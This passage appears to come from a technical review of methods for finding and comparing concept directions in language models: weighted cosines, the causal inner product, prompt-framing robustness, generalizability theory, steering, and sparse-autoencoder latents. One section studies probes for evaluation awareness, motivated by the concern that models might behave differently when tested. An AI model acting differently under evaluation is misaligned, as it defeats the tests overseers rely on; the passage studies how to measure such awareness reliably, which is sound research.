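The same two vectors can agree on one dataset and disagree on another. If the variances in the worked example are swapped, so that the second dimension has variance 100, the weighted cosine of w_A and w_B falls from 0.995 to almost −1. A weighted cosine is therefore meaningful only relative to the dataset used to compute Σ, and two vectors that agree on city sentences may disagree on a model's answers in conversation.

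The choice of covariance also matters. The formula above uses the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. With the within-class covariance, the relationship between weighted cosine and AUROC becomes curved, and R² falls from 0.98 to 0.83. Keeping only the variance of each dimension and dropping the covariances between dimensions lowers R² to 0.44 on the truth datasets and 0.002 on the general benchmarks. Unequal class sizes make the line steeper, so results from datasets with different balances don't fall on a single line. Using the test data's mean difference in place of its probe gives an R² of 0.79, because the mathematics relies on a reference close to the Fisher direction.

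A high weighted cosine also doesn't rule out that a score follows a neighbour concept. In Klein's four-statement example, the pure truth score correlates at 0.89 with a score that adds half the likelihood, mostly because both separate true statements from false ones. If the truth and likelihood labels always matched, even a pure likelihood score would correlate with the truth score at 1, so the data must include statements that are true but unlikely or false but likely.

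### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derived their measure of similarity from the model's vocabulary. A model has an unembedding vector γ for every token, and the dot product of γ with the final activation determines how probable that token is as the next one. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix M and every final activation by the inverse of Mᵀ leaves the dot products, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between these versions, but the cosines between vectors can differ. For example, stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98.

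Park and colleagues choose a version by requiring certain concepts to be at right angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assume that a random word's score on one such concept is independent of its score on the other. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, and they pick the simplest:

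⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here u and v are directions among unembedding vectors, such as the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", and Cov(γ) is the covariance of unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The inverse appears because u and v are patterns. Substituting each filter's pattern, a = Σw, turns w_Aᵀ Σ w_B into a_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a_B, so uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v is the numerator of the weighted cosine with the vocabulary as the dataset. For directions among final activations, the same theory uses Cov(γ) instead of its inverse.

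Some evidence suggests that this change of geometry is useful for words. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained SAEs on unembedding vectors and got meaningful features only after whitening the vectors. Whitening multiplies them by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so that their ordinary dot product equals the causal one.

The right angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeated the analysis with word categories made of random, unrelated objects, and with an untrained unembedding matrix. The directions were nearly perpendicular in both cases, as were those for joy and sadness, which we would expect to be opposite. Whitening pushes all the token vectors towards right angles, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. According to the same paper, the theory also defines concepts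 through pairs of single tokens, and it is unclear how to do this for truthfulness or sycophancy.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the causal geometry helps to move concepts between languages. They whitened each language's representations, found the rotation that best matched one to the other, and undid the whitening. They then repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the same eigenvalues but random axes. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and the fake ones beat it in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). Both rates are near 50%, so neither version did noticeably better than no whitening. They conclude that any benefit comes from spectral regularisation (damping high-variance directions), not from the particular axes of the causal geometry. The experiment used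 only the inverse form, so it is less informative about the form that the theory gives for activations.

All three researchers have since argued for a more complicated geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that no flat geometry captures how representations determine output probabilities, and that probe vectors and activation differences belong to two different spaces. If so, the plain cosine between a probe and a mean difference compares vectors from different spaces, which is consistent with the distinction between filters and patterns.

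### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Do two mean differences or SAE decoder vectors point the same way? | Plain cosine | Split-half cosine, shuffled labels, unrelated concepts with the same template |
| Do two probes score the same texts alike? | Covariance-weighted cosine on those texts | Weighted cosines of random and unrelated directions on the same texts |
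| Does a probe match a mean difference from the same data? | Plain cosine, after converting the probe to a pattern | Split-half cosine of each |
| Does a direction separate the classes in another labelled dataset? | AUROC on that dataset | 0.5, and a probe trained on that dataset |
| Do two directions steer the model alike? | Steering with both, at equal side effects | Steering with random and shuffled-label directions |
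| Are two word-level concepts separate in the vocabulary? | Causal inner product | Random word categories |

When two probes have a low plain cosine but a high weighted cosine, they differ mainly in dimensions that do not affect their scores on the dataset used for the weighting. They may still disagree on texts whose activations vary along those dimensions, so it helps to recompute the weighted cosine on the texts where the direction will be used.

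## Checking that a direction survives a change of prompt

A split-half cosine shows whether a direction repeats when the examples change. Most directions also depend on the wording of a prompt, which is one of many a researcher could have chosen. If a new wording gives a different vector, any comparison with directions from other datasets or models partly reflects the choice of wording, so changing the prompt is the first test to run.

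### One concept, 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran this test on evaluation awareness, a model's internal sign that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it because safety tests would be misleading if models behaved differently during them. The usual method takes the mean difference between prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, but it doesn't specify how to word either description.

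Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, which gave 36 directions per model. One evaluation framing describes a trial environment that an oversight team is monitoring. One deployment framing describes a private chat with an ordinary person, and another describes an agent midway through a live job. The task text inside the framings was identical, so only the framings could make the directions differ. The experiment covered ten open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

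Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, each on a different half of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37. Using more tasks would not have made these directions agree, since the direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. The task text is the same on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels, which leaves the effect of the framing.

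For the same reason, the 0.9995 is weak evidence of reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model graded the same 20 responses twice with the same instructions. The two sets of grades were identical, and the paper points out that the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would have been the same for a bad judge.

Noël also found that about 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If the parts specific to different framings are unrelated, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.67 when they share an evaluation framing, 0.59 when they share a deployment framing, and 0.27 when they share neither. Each direction shares its evaluation framing with five others, its deployment framing with another five, and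 neither with the remaining 25. Averaging the three cosines in those proportions gives 0.37, which matches the measured value. If two researchers each write their own evaluation and deployment framings, their directions should therefore have a cosine closer to 0.27.

### A scaling result that depends on the framing

Researchers have used evaluation-awareness directions to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. They score each model by how well its direction separates evaluation items from deployment items in a set of 400. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. Noël computed it for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, all with the oversight framing on the evaluation side.

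| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness appears to grow with size under the first framing and to shrink under the last. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

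Correlations over four models are noisy, and Noël calculates that noise alone would probably also produce both positive and negative correlations for every evaluation framing. Splitting the test items in half and estimating each pair's slope on both halves gives better evidence. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, so the slope depends mostly on the pair of framings, not on the particular test items. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, though 67% of the pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2 had positive correlations.

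Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had reported correlations of opposite sign. Noël notes that both fall within the range of the 36 pairs and takes this to suggest that the framings are no more varied than those in actual use. This is weak support, because a range of −0.99 to +0.94 would include almost any published correlation.

### Generalizability theory

Noël analyses these scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory treats every choice in a measurement, such as the framing or the test items, as a draw from a larger set of acceptable choices. It then estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from each source:

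score = overall average + model + framing + items + interactions

The model term measures differences between models that hold across framings, which is what researchers want. The framing term doesn't affect the ranking, since a framing that raises every model's score by 0.05 leaves the order unchanged. The interaction between model and framing does change the order. In the table, the 7B model has the highest score under the agent framing and the lowest under the production-service framing.

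The generalizability coefficient summarises how well a design ranks the models:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf the variance of the model-by-framing interaction, σ²_mi the variance of the model-by-item interaction, and σ²_res the remaining variance. The design averages over k framings and n blocks of items. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes a similar coefficient as the proportion of the observed variance that a new sample of instruments and repetitions would reproduce.

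In the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models made up 0.8% of the total variance. With one framing and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, because a larger n shrinks the model-by-item term, σ²_mi/n, but not the model-by-framing term, σ²_mf. If σ²_mf is the only error left at that limit, it must be about 47 times the variance between models, since 1/(1 + 47) ≈ 0.021. An unlimited number of framings would remove σ²_mf and raise the coefficient to 0.54, but no higher, because the model-by-item interaction would remain.

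*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) gives the standard names for the two steps. A generalizability study estimates the variances, and a decision study puts them into the formula to compare designs that nobody has run yet, which shows whether to spend effort on more items or more framings.

A researcher who uses only one framing cannot detect this problem. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains why for graded essays. When the prompt is fixed, its interaction with what is being measured counts as true variance instead of error, which raises the reliability coefficient. Similarly, models scored under one framing could keep their order across new test items but change order under another framing.

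### A control direction with no information about evaluation

The separation score ignores the sign and takes the best layer, so even a direction with no information about evaluation scores above 0. To measure how high such a direction scores, Noël shuffled the labels within pairs in Manek's published data, where each pair contains the same question with two different answers. Over 200 shuffles for each of eight combinations of model and prompt format, this control reached 70% to 116% of the published score, and exceeded it in two combinations.

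Shuffled labels can be a misleading control when the pair differences all point the same way, as they did in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy data. This is less of a concern here, because a direction from a single pair had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from all the pairs.

Much of the control's success comes from the test items. The evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests. A classifier that counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. The two groups differ so much that even a random direction picks up some of the difference, and choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises its score further. Whether a model beat its control also depended on where the framing was placed. One model beat its control only when the framing was in the system message, and two others only when it was in the user's message.

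### How far the study generalises

Noël's main coefficients come from four models in one family, so the estimate of σ²_m, the variance between models, is very imprecise. Even with five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. When Noël repeated the analysis, the single-framing coefficient was 0.067 in Qwen3 and 0.263 in OLMo-2. Both are far below the conventional target of 0.80, but the second is more than ten times Noël's headline figure. The model-by-framing interaction was larger than the variance between models in every family.

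The set of framings was also designed, and a narrower set would have given a smaller interaction. The cosines between directions are better supported, since they come from ten models in four families. These results concern the method for measuring evaluation awareness and don't show that models lack it.

### Prompts that cancel and prompts that don't

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found directions that barely depend on the prompt format. They used language models to write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting, and computed a mean difference for each pair. They then placed the same stories in five formats, including the bare text, a user's message and a model's reply. In three model families, the average cosine between directions from different formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98.

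In Noël's study, the two framings create the contrast, so changing either one changes what is being compared. Scherbakov and colleagues instead put the same format around both stories, so subtraction removes any shift that the format adds equally to every activation. Their contrast comes from the stories, and the median cosine fell to about 0.87 when a different language model wrote them. The directions that changed most between formats concerned how a response is produced, such as verbosity or writing out one's reasoning.

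Using the same prompt for true and false statements doesn't always cancel the prompt's effect on a truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained truth probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the two probes were almost at right angles, even though true and false statements had the same template. Removing the "Answer:" cue brought the direction back close to that of the bare statements, while changing its colon to a full stop made little difference. The cue may make the model start working out its reply at the token where the researchers read the activation. The template would then change how truth affects the activation, rather than only adding the same shift to true and false statements.

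Plain cosines can exaggerate the disagreement between probes, but here the scores changed too. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on simple facts in the question template. Probes trained with four differently worded instructions, all ending in "Answer:", agreed closely with each other, so testing only small rewordings would have missed the problem.

### Vectors that differ but still work

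A change of format can matter more than a change of concept. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, such as antonym and cause–effect, in four models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a new word to apply it to. The three formats were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

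They compared function vectors with concept vectors. Both are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For function vectors, they chose the heads that did most to restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt were scrambled. For concept vectors, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, even when the prompts had different formats.

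In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts in the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90 across all seven relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The shared format acts like the shared raters in Campbell and Fiske's example. Part of the reason may be that function vectors are sums with no negative examples subtracted, so nothing removes the effect of the format.

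Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, which was partly expected because Opiełka and colleagues had chosen the heads for that property. Steering is a more independent test. They gave the model prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and steered it towards antonyms. For the word "salty", the function vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but the one from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English questions, 54 from French questions and 35 from multiple-choice questions.

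Concept vectors were more stable across formats, but function vectors usually had larger effects when the format matched, and concept vectors did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The two kinds of vector also came from largely different sets of attention heads. So the vector that is most stable across formats may not be the one the model uses to do the task, and a test of stability cannot replace a causal test.

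Conversely, vectors that point in different directions can steer about equally well, as Venkatesh and Kurapath also reported. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the prompt types. Yet the vectors' average steering effects were similar, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were mostly easy to steer with the others.

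Braun concludes that steering success depends more on how the model represents the behaviour than on the prompt. Consistent with this, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that, across six models and 38 datasets, the separation between positive and negative activations correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering worked.

Similar steering effects don't show that two vectors capture the same thing. Braun's vectors were similar in which behaviours they steered easily, but much less similar in which individual questions responded, and for some prompt types their effects across questions were negatively correlated. Averages over a few hundred questions hide this. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports an even larger gap between similarity in direction and similarity in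 effect. Vectors trained by optimisation had absolute cosines of at most 0.04 with mean-difference vectors but changed behaviour by comparable amounts. Using two such vectors as measurements would require checking that they give similar scores to the same texts.

### A procedure

The number of framings needed depends on the purpose. Six on each side were enough for Noël to show the instability. To rank models with a coefficient of 0.80, Noël estimates that about nine are needed if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, or ten based on the OLMo-2 data. A stricter analysis that separates the two sides requires 56 evaluation framings. Given the differences measured between the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would be enough without adding items.

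Averaging directions over framings also helps. Using Noël's variance shares, the expected cosine between two averaged directions, each from its own k framings per side, is about

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.71/k)

This gives 0.28 for one framing, 0.70 for six, 0.79 for ten and 0.90 for 24. An averaged direction keeps what the framings share, which could still be something other than the concept, such as formal wording.

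A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Write at least six framings for each side of the contrast, and at least ten before comparing models. Ask several people to write them independently, so that they vary as much as real usage does.
2. Combine every positive framing with every negative one around identical task text, and divide the tasks into separate blocks. If the study compares models, run every model on every combination.
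3. Repeat the extraction in at least one different format, such as multiple choice, and at a different token position.
4. Report separate cosines for directions that share both framings, one framing or neither. For probes, use the covariance-weighted cosine. Then test each direction on text in a framing that played no part in extracting it.
5. Score a shuffled-label direction and a random one in exactly the same way as the real direction, including the choice of layer.
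6. Publish the score for every framing, the variance components and an interval for the coefficient. Analyse the two sides as separate factors. When Noël treated the 36 pairs as 36 independent framings, the coefficient for the full design rose from 0.26 to 0.63.
7. State which layers and tokens the analysis included, how it cut long prompts and even which line endings the file used. Noël tried 12 processing variants that all fitted one published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other source.

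## How far the extraction methods agree in practice

A concept direction depends on both the framing of the prompt and the extraction method. Researchers have compared extraction methods by the cosine similarity between their vectors, how well each vector detects the concept, and how strongly it steers the model. These comparisons often give different results for the same pair of vectors.

### Cosines between methods

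None of the studies described here measured the cosines among all four kinds of direction for one concept, but some report them for pairs.

| Pair of directions | Study | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe and mean difference | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Regularised Fisher direction and mean difference | Sadeghi and Becker | 0.25 to 0.46 |
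| First principal component and mean difference | Venkatesh and Kurapath | −0.54 to 0.32 |

The first two rows both compare a probe with a mean difference, yet their ranges don't overlap. Regularisation may explain part of the gap, since a strong penalty pulls a logistic probe towards the mean difference.

Venkatesh and Kurapath ran PCA on the activations rather than on the differences within each pair, so their component follows whatever varies most across the prompts. Because the component's sign is arbitrary, the ten cosines are taken in absolute value. They average 0.26, not far above the chance level of 0.1 for an effective dimension of 100.

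Their finding that the two kinds of vector steer alike is also weak evidence that the methods found the same thing, because the test barely separates a different extraction method from a random perturbation. As a control, they added random perpendicular vectors to the mean difference, which changed the ratings of the steered text by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations on average. Replacing the mean difference with the principal component changed them by up to 0.25.

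The cosine similarity between vectors also depends on which layers they are meant to steer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared sycophancy vectors in a small Llama model. Methods that steer at every layer produced vectors with low similarity to one another, even at layers where they reproduced the effect of a sycophantic prompt well. Vectors for steering a single layer were more similar to one another, but nearly perpendicular to the all-layer vectors. A single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect, while an all-layer method can divide it among the layers in many ways.

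### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along the regularised family of directions that runs from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness they used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, each with true and false answers, and for sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They tried 13 values of the regularisation strength λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, plus the mean difference itself.

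For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

A stronger push changes the model's output more, so a direction could look better just because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, they measured each direction's side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence it caused in next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, then compared all directions at the same small divergence.

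| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Steering at λ = τ (mean difference = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
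| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

The direction that steered best was always closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected best. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ detected the concept almost perfectly but steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference detected both concepts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still steered the model, so a low AUROC does not rule out a working steering vector.

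The plain cosine explains much of the steering result. Suppose that only the part of a push along the mean difference Δ changes the behaviour. The effect of a direction w, relative to that of Δ, is then about

(a_w / a_Δ) × cos(w, Δ)

where a_w and a_Δ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the allowed side effect. Near the best probe the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for Δ, which cannot make up for so low a cosine. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or more in all six cases. The prediction was too low for sentiment, though. At λ = 100τ in Qwen it gave 1.19 times the effect of the mean difference, and the measured figure was 1.51, so some of the steering must come from outside Δ.

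The 59 of 60 result mentioned earlier comes from repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model. The one exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Sadeghi and Becker treated every direction within one standard error of the best as tied with it. In 55 of the 59 cases, no direction was tied for best at both detection and steering. The pattern held when the probe and the steering prompt used matched texts. It also held when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation reached the same side effect.

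The gap between detecting and steering varies by concept. For a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer at all, steering with the best probe made the model say "I don't know" more often on uncertain errors, and the increase was 73% to 100% as large as with the mean difference. The study computed its directions by formula instead of training probes, and it included no SAE latents.

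A further experiment transferred directions from one model to another through linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, while the transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own. In two of the sentiment cases, the transferred mean difference had a cosine of −0.17 or −0.02 with Gemma's own but still steered Gemma about 70% as strongly. This is probably because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along axes unrelated to sentiment.

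### Detection on new data

A ranking of methods on one dataset may not hold on another. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained hallucination detectors on activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out question-answering examples, a logistic probe at the best layer was 92.8% accurate, and the principal-component method from *Representation Engineering* was 77.3% accurate. When they applied the directions from the question-answering data to a more general set of hallucinations, the principal-component method was 80.1% accurate and the logistic probe 71.0%.

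A detector that flagged almost nothing was 67.3% accurate on the general set, so the probe's score is even weaker than it looks. The probe may have relied on features specific to question answering, and training on more data of the same kind would also encourage this. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction, so a threshold that no longer fit the new texts could have caused part of the drop. AUROC would have removed this ambiguity because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

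### SAE latents against supervised directions

The main comparison of SAE latents with the other methods is the AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It takes concepts from the latents of an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2 models and gives each a text description with positive and negative examples. A judge rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings (*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, 2026), so a vector that adds the concept but ruins the text scores badly.

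AxBench's main result is that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". According to Sadeghi and Becker, it also found that a trained probe and a mean difference detect concepts about equally well but steer differently. The benchmark's concepts come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so each one has a latent that supposedly represents it, which should favour the SAE. But if a latent's description is wrong, the supervised methods learn the described concept while the latent represents something else, so a low score for the latent may reflect a bad label rather than a bad direction.

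Later work disputes how general the result is. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings on two layers of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and labels from Stack Exchange forums. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* steered answers towards levels of thinking such as understanding and evaluating. For understanding, its optimised sparse features scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for the mean difference and 0.907 for a dense version of the optimisation. Most of the gain over the mean difference therefore came from the optimisation and not from the sparse features.

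AxBench scores are also hard to compare with results measured at a fixed side effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's best average score across steering strengths, with no minimum quality. When it added a minimum for fluency and instruction following, the methods ranked the same, but concepts began to drop out once the minimum passed 1.2 on the two-point scale. At 1.7, no concept met the minimum for every method.

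Results on the benchmark also show that a method can steer well but detect concepts poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained two kinds of adapter on 500 AxBench concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. An adapter that learns a shift of the activations scored 0.867 for steering, close to the 0.914 of a larger adapter that changes the weights. For detection, the first adapter had an AUROC of only 0.571, compared with 0.686 for the larger one.

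Detection scores also depend on which token's score the tester uses. AxBench scores every token and keeps the highest. When Sadeghi and Becker scored their directions that way instead of at the last token, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. They had fitted the directions at the last token, so this doesn't show that AxBench's rule is worse for directions fitted on all tokens.

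### Why a matching SAE latent is weak confirmation

In principle, an SAE latent should be the best second check on a concept direction, because the two are learned from different data. Probes and PCA learn from the concept's own examples, while the SAE learns from the Pile, a large general text collection (*MAxBench*, 2026).

Researchers usually choose the latent with the same labelled examples that produced the other direction, or pick the latent closest to that direction. Either choice builds in some agreement. Among 16,384 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a fixed direction has a cosine of about 0.08 with it, and this rises to about 0.4 if the vectors span only 100 dimensions. A cosine of 0.4 between a mean difference and the best-matching latent may therefore be weak evidence that the two methods agree.

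The latents also change from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% in smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

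Many of the unshared latents are still meaningful. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its written explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Failing to find an honesty latent in a second SAE is therefore poor evidence that the one in the first SAE is an accident. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between SAEs that penalise total activity than between those that cap the number of active latents, and less overlap between larger SAEs.

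The size of an SAE affects what its latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger SAEs were new, and adding them to a smaller SAE improved its reconstruction. Others were finer versions or combinations of latents already in the smaller SAE. When Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on an SAE's decoder vectors, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

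SAEs can combine several concepts in one latent because training rewards using few latents at a time. An SAE needs only six latents to describe three colours and three shapes, but then a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each pairing, every object activates only one. The nine-latent SAE reconstructs the same data more sparsely but has no latent for "blue".

An example shows what splitting does to the comparison with a mean difference. Suppose honesty has four equally common forms. Each moves the activation one unit along a common axis and one unit along an axis of its own, all perpendicular, and the negative examples stay at 0. An SAE learns one latent for each form:

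- The mean difference is one unit along the common axis and a quarter of a unit along each of the other four. It separates all honest examples from the rest, with an AUROC of 1.
- Each latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.79 with the mean difference.
- Each latent is active on only a quarter of the honest examples and ties with the negatives on the others, so its AUROC is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

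By cosine the latent looks like strong confirmation, and by detection it looks nearly useless, though the SAE has described the data perfectly.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked SAE latents in a Gemma-2 model by how well they separated examples labelled for sentiment. Most latents with a high cosine similarity to a sentiment probe ranked near the top, but several ranked low, which the paper attributes to feature splitting. Choosing only the top latent would miss these low-ranked ones.

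Good scores on standard SAE tests aren't conclusive either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

### One concept, several subspaces

The deeper difficulty is that a model may represent the same concept in more than one place. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested this with BERT, an older text model, on short biographies labelled with 2 genders and 28 professions. They used each method to find a subspace, a set of one or more directions, for a concept. They then trained one classifier to predict the concept from the subspace alone (retention) and another to predict it from what remained after removing the subspace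 (leakage). If a subspace fully contains the concept, retention is high and the leakage classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class, which for gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Method for finding the gender subspace | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Fisher discriminant | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Covariance between activations and labels | 99.1% | 58.6% |
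| LEACE, a method for erasing concepts | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Random subspace | 60.3% | 99.1% |

The first four methods are equivalent on retention. But gender was almost as easy to predict after removing the logistic direction as after removing a random one. Plenty of information about gender therefore lies outside the logistic direction, so that direction cannot be the only gender direction in BERT.

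The distinction between filters and patterns explains most of the table. With two classes, the covariance between activations and labels is a multiple of the mean difference Δ, so the third row is the mean-difference direction. Removing Δ makes the two class averages equal, so no linear classifier can then do better than guessing on the data used to compute them. Removing a filter leaves a gap between the averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the remaining component has an AUROC of 0.63 after removing the Fisher direction and 0.5 after removing the mean difference.

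LEACE uses both vectors. For two classes, the part it removes from an activation h works out as

Δ × (Δᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ h) / (Δᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ Δ)

The fraction that LEACE subtracts along Δ is a score from the Fisher filter, which is why LEACE matches the discriminant on retention and the mean difference on leakage. LEACE's leakage is above 53.5% because Naowarat and colleagues found the subspace on one part of the data and tested it on another.

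The extraction method also affects how well a subspace isolates its concept from others. Naowarat and colleagues tried to predict gender from each profession subspace. A classifier that learned nothing about gender would have an error rate of 46.5%. The actual error was 26.6% with the Fisher discriminant and LEACE, 13.5% with logistic regression, and only 0.8% with the two methods based directly on class averages. The averages probably pick up gender because some professions have far more men than women, or the reverse. However, removing the logistic profession subspace barely affected gender prediction, while removing the LEACE one raised the error from 0.9% to 15.1%.

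These subspaces can also fail on new cases. In one test on HuBERT, a speech model, LEACE was used to find a subspace for speaker identity from recordings of 40 people. For 40 other people, a classifier identified the speaker 48.9% of the time from the subspace and 54.4% of the time from what remained after the subspace was removed. When the subspace was found from the same people used in the test, the classifier did no better than guessing on what remained. These results come from one text model and one speech model, both much older than current language models, so current models may give different figures even if they have the same problem.

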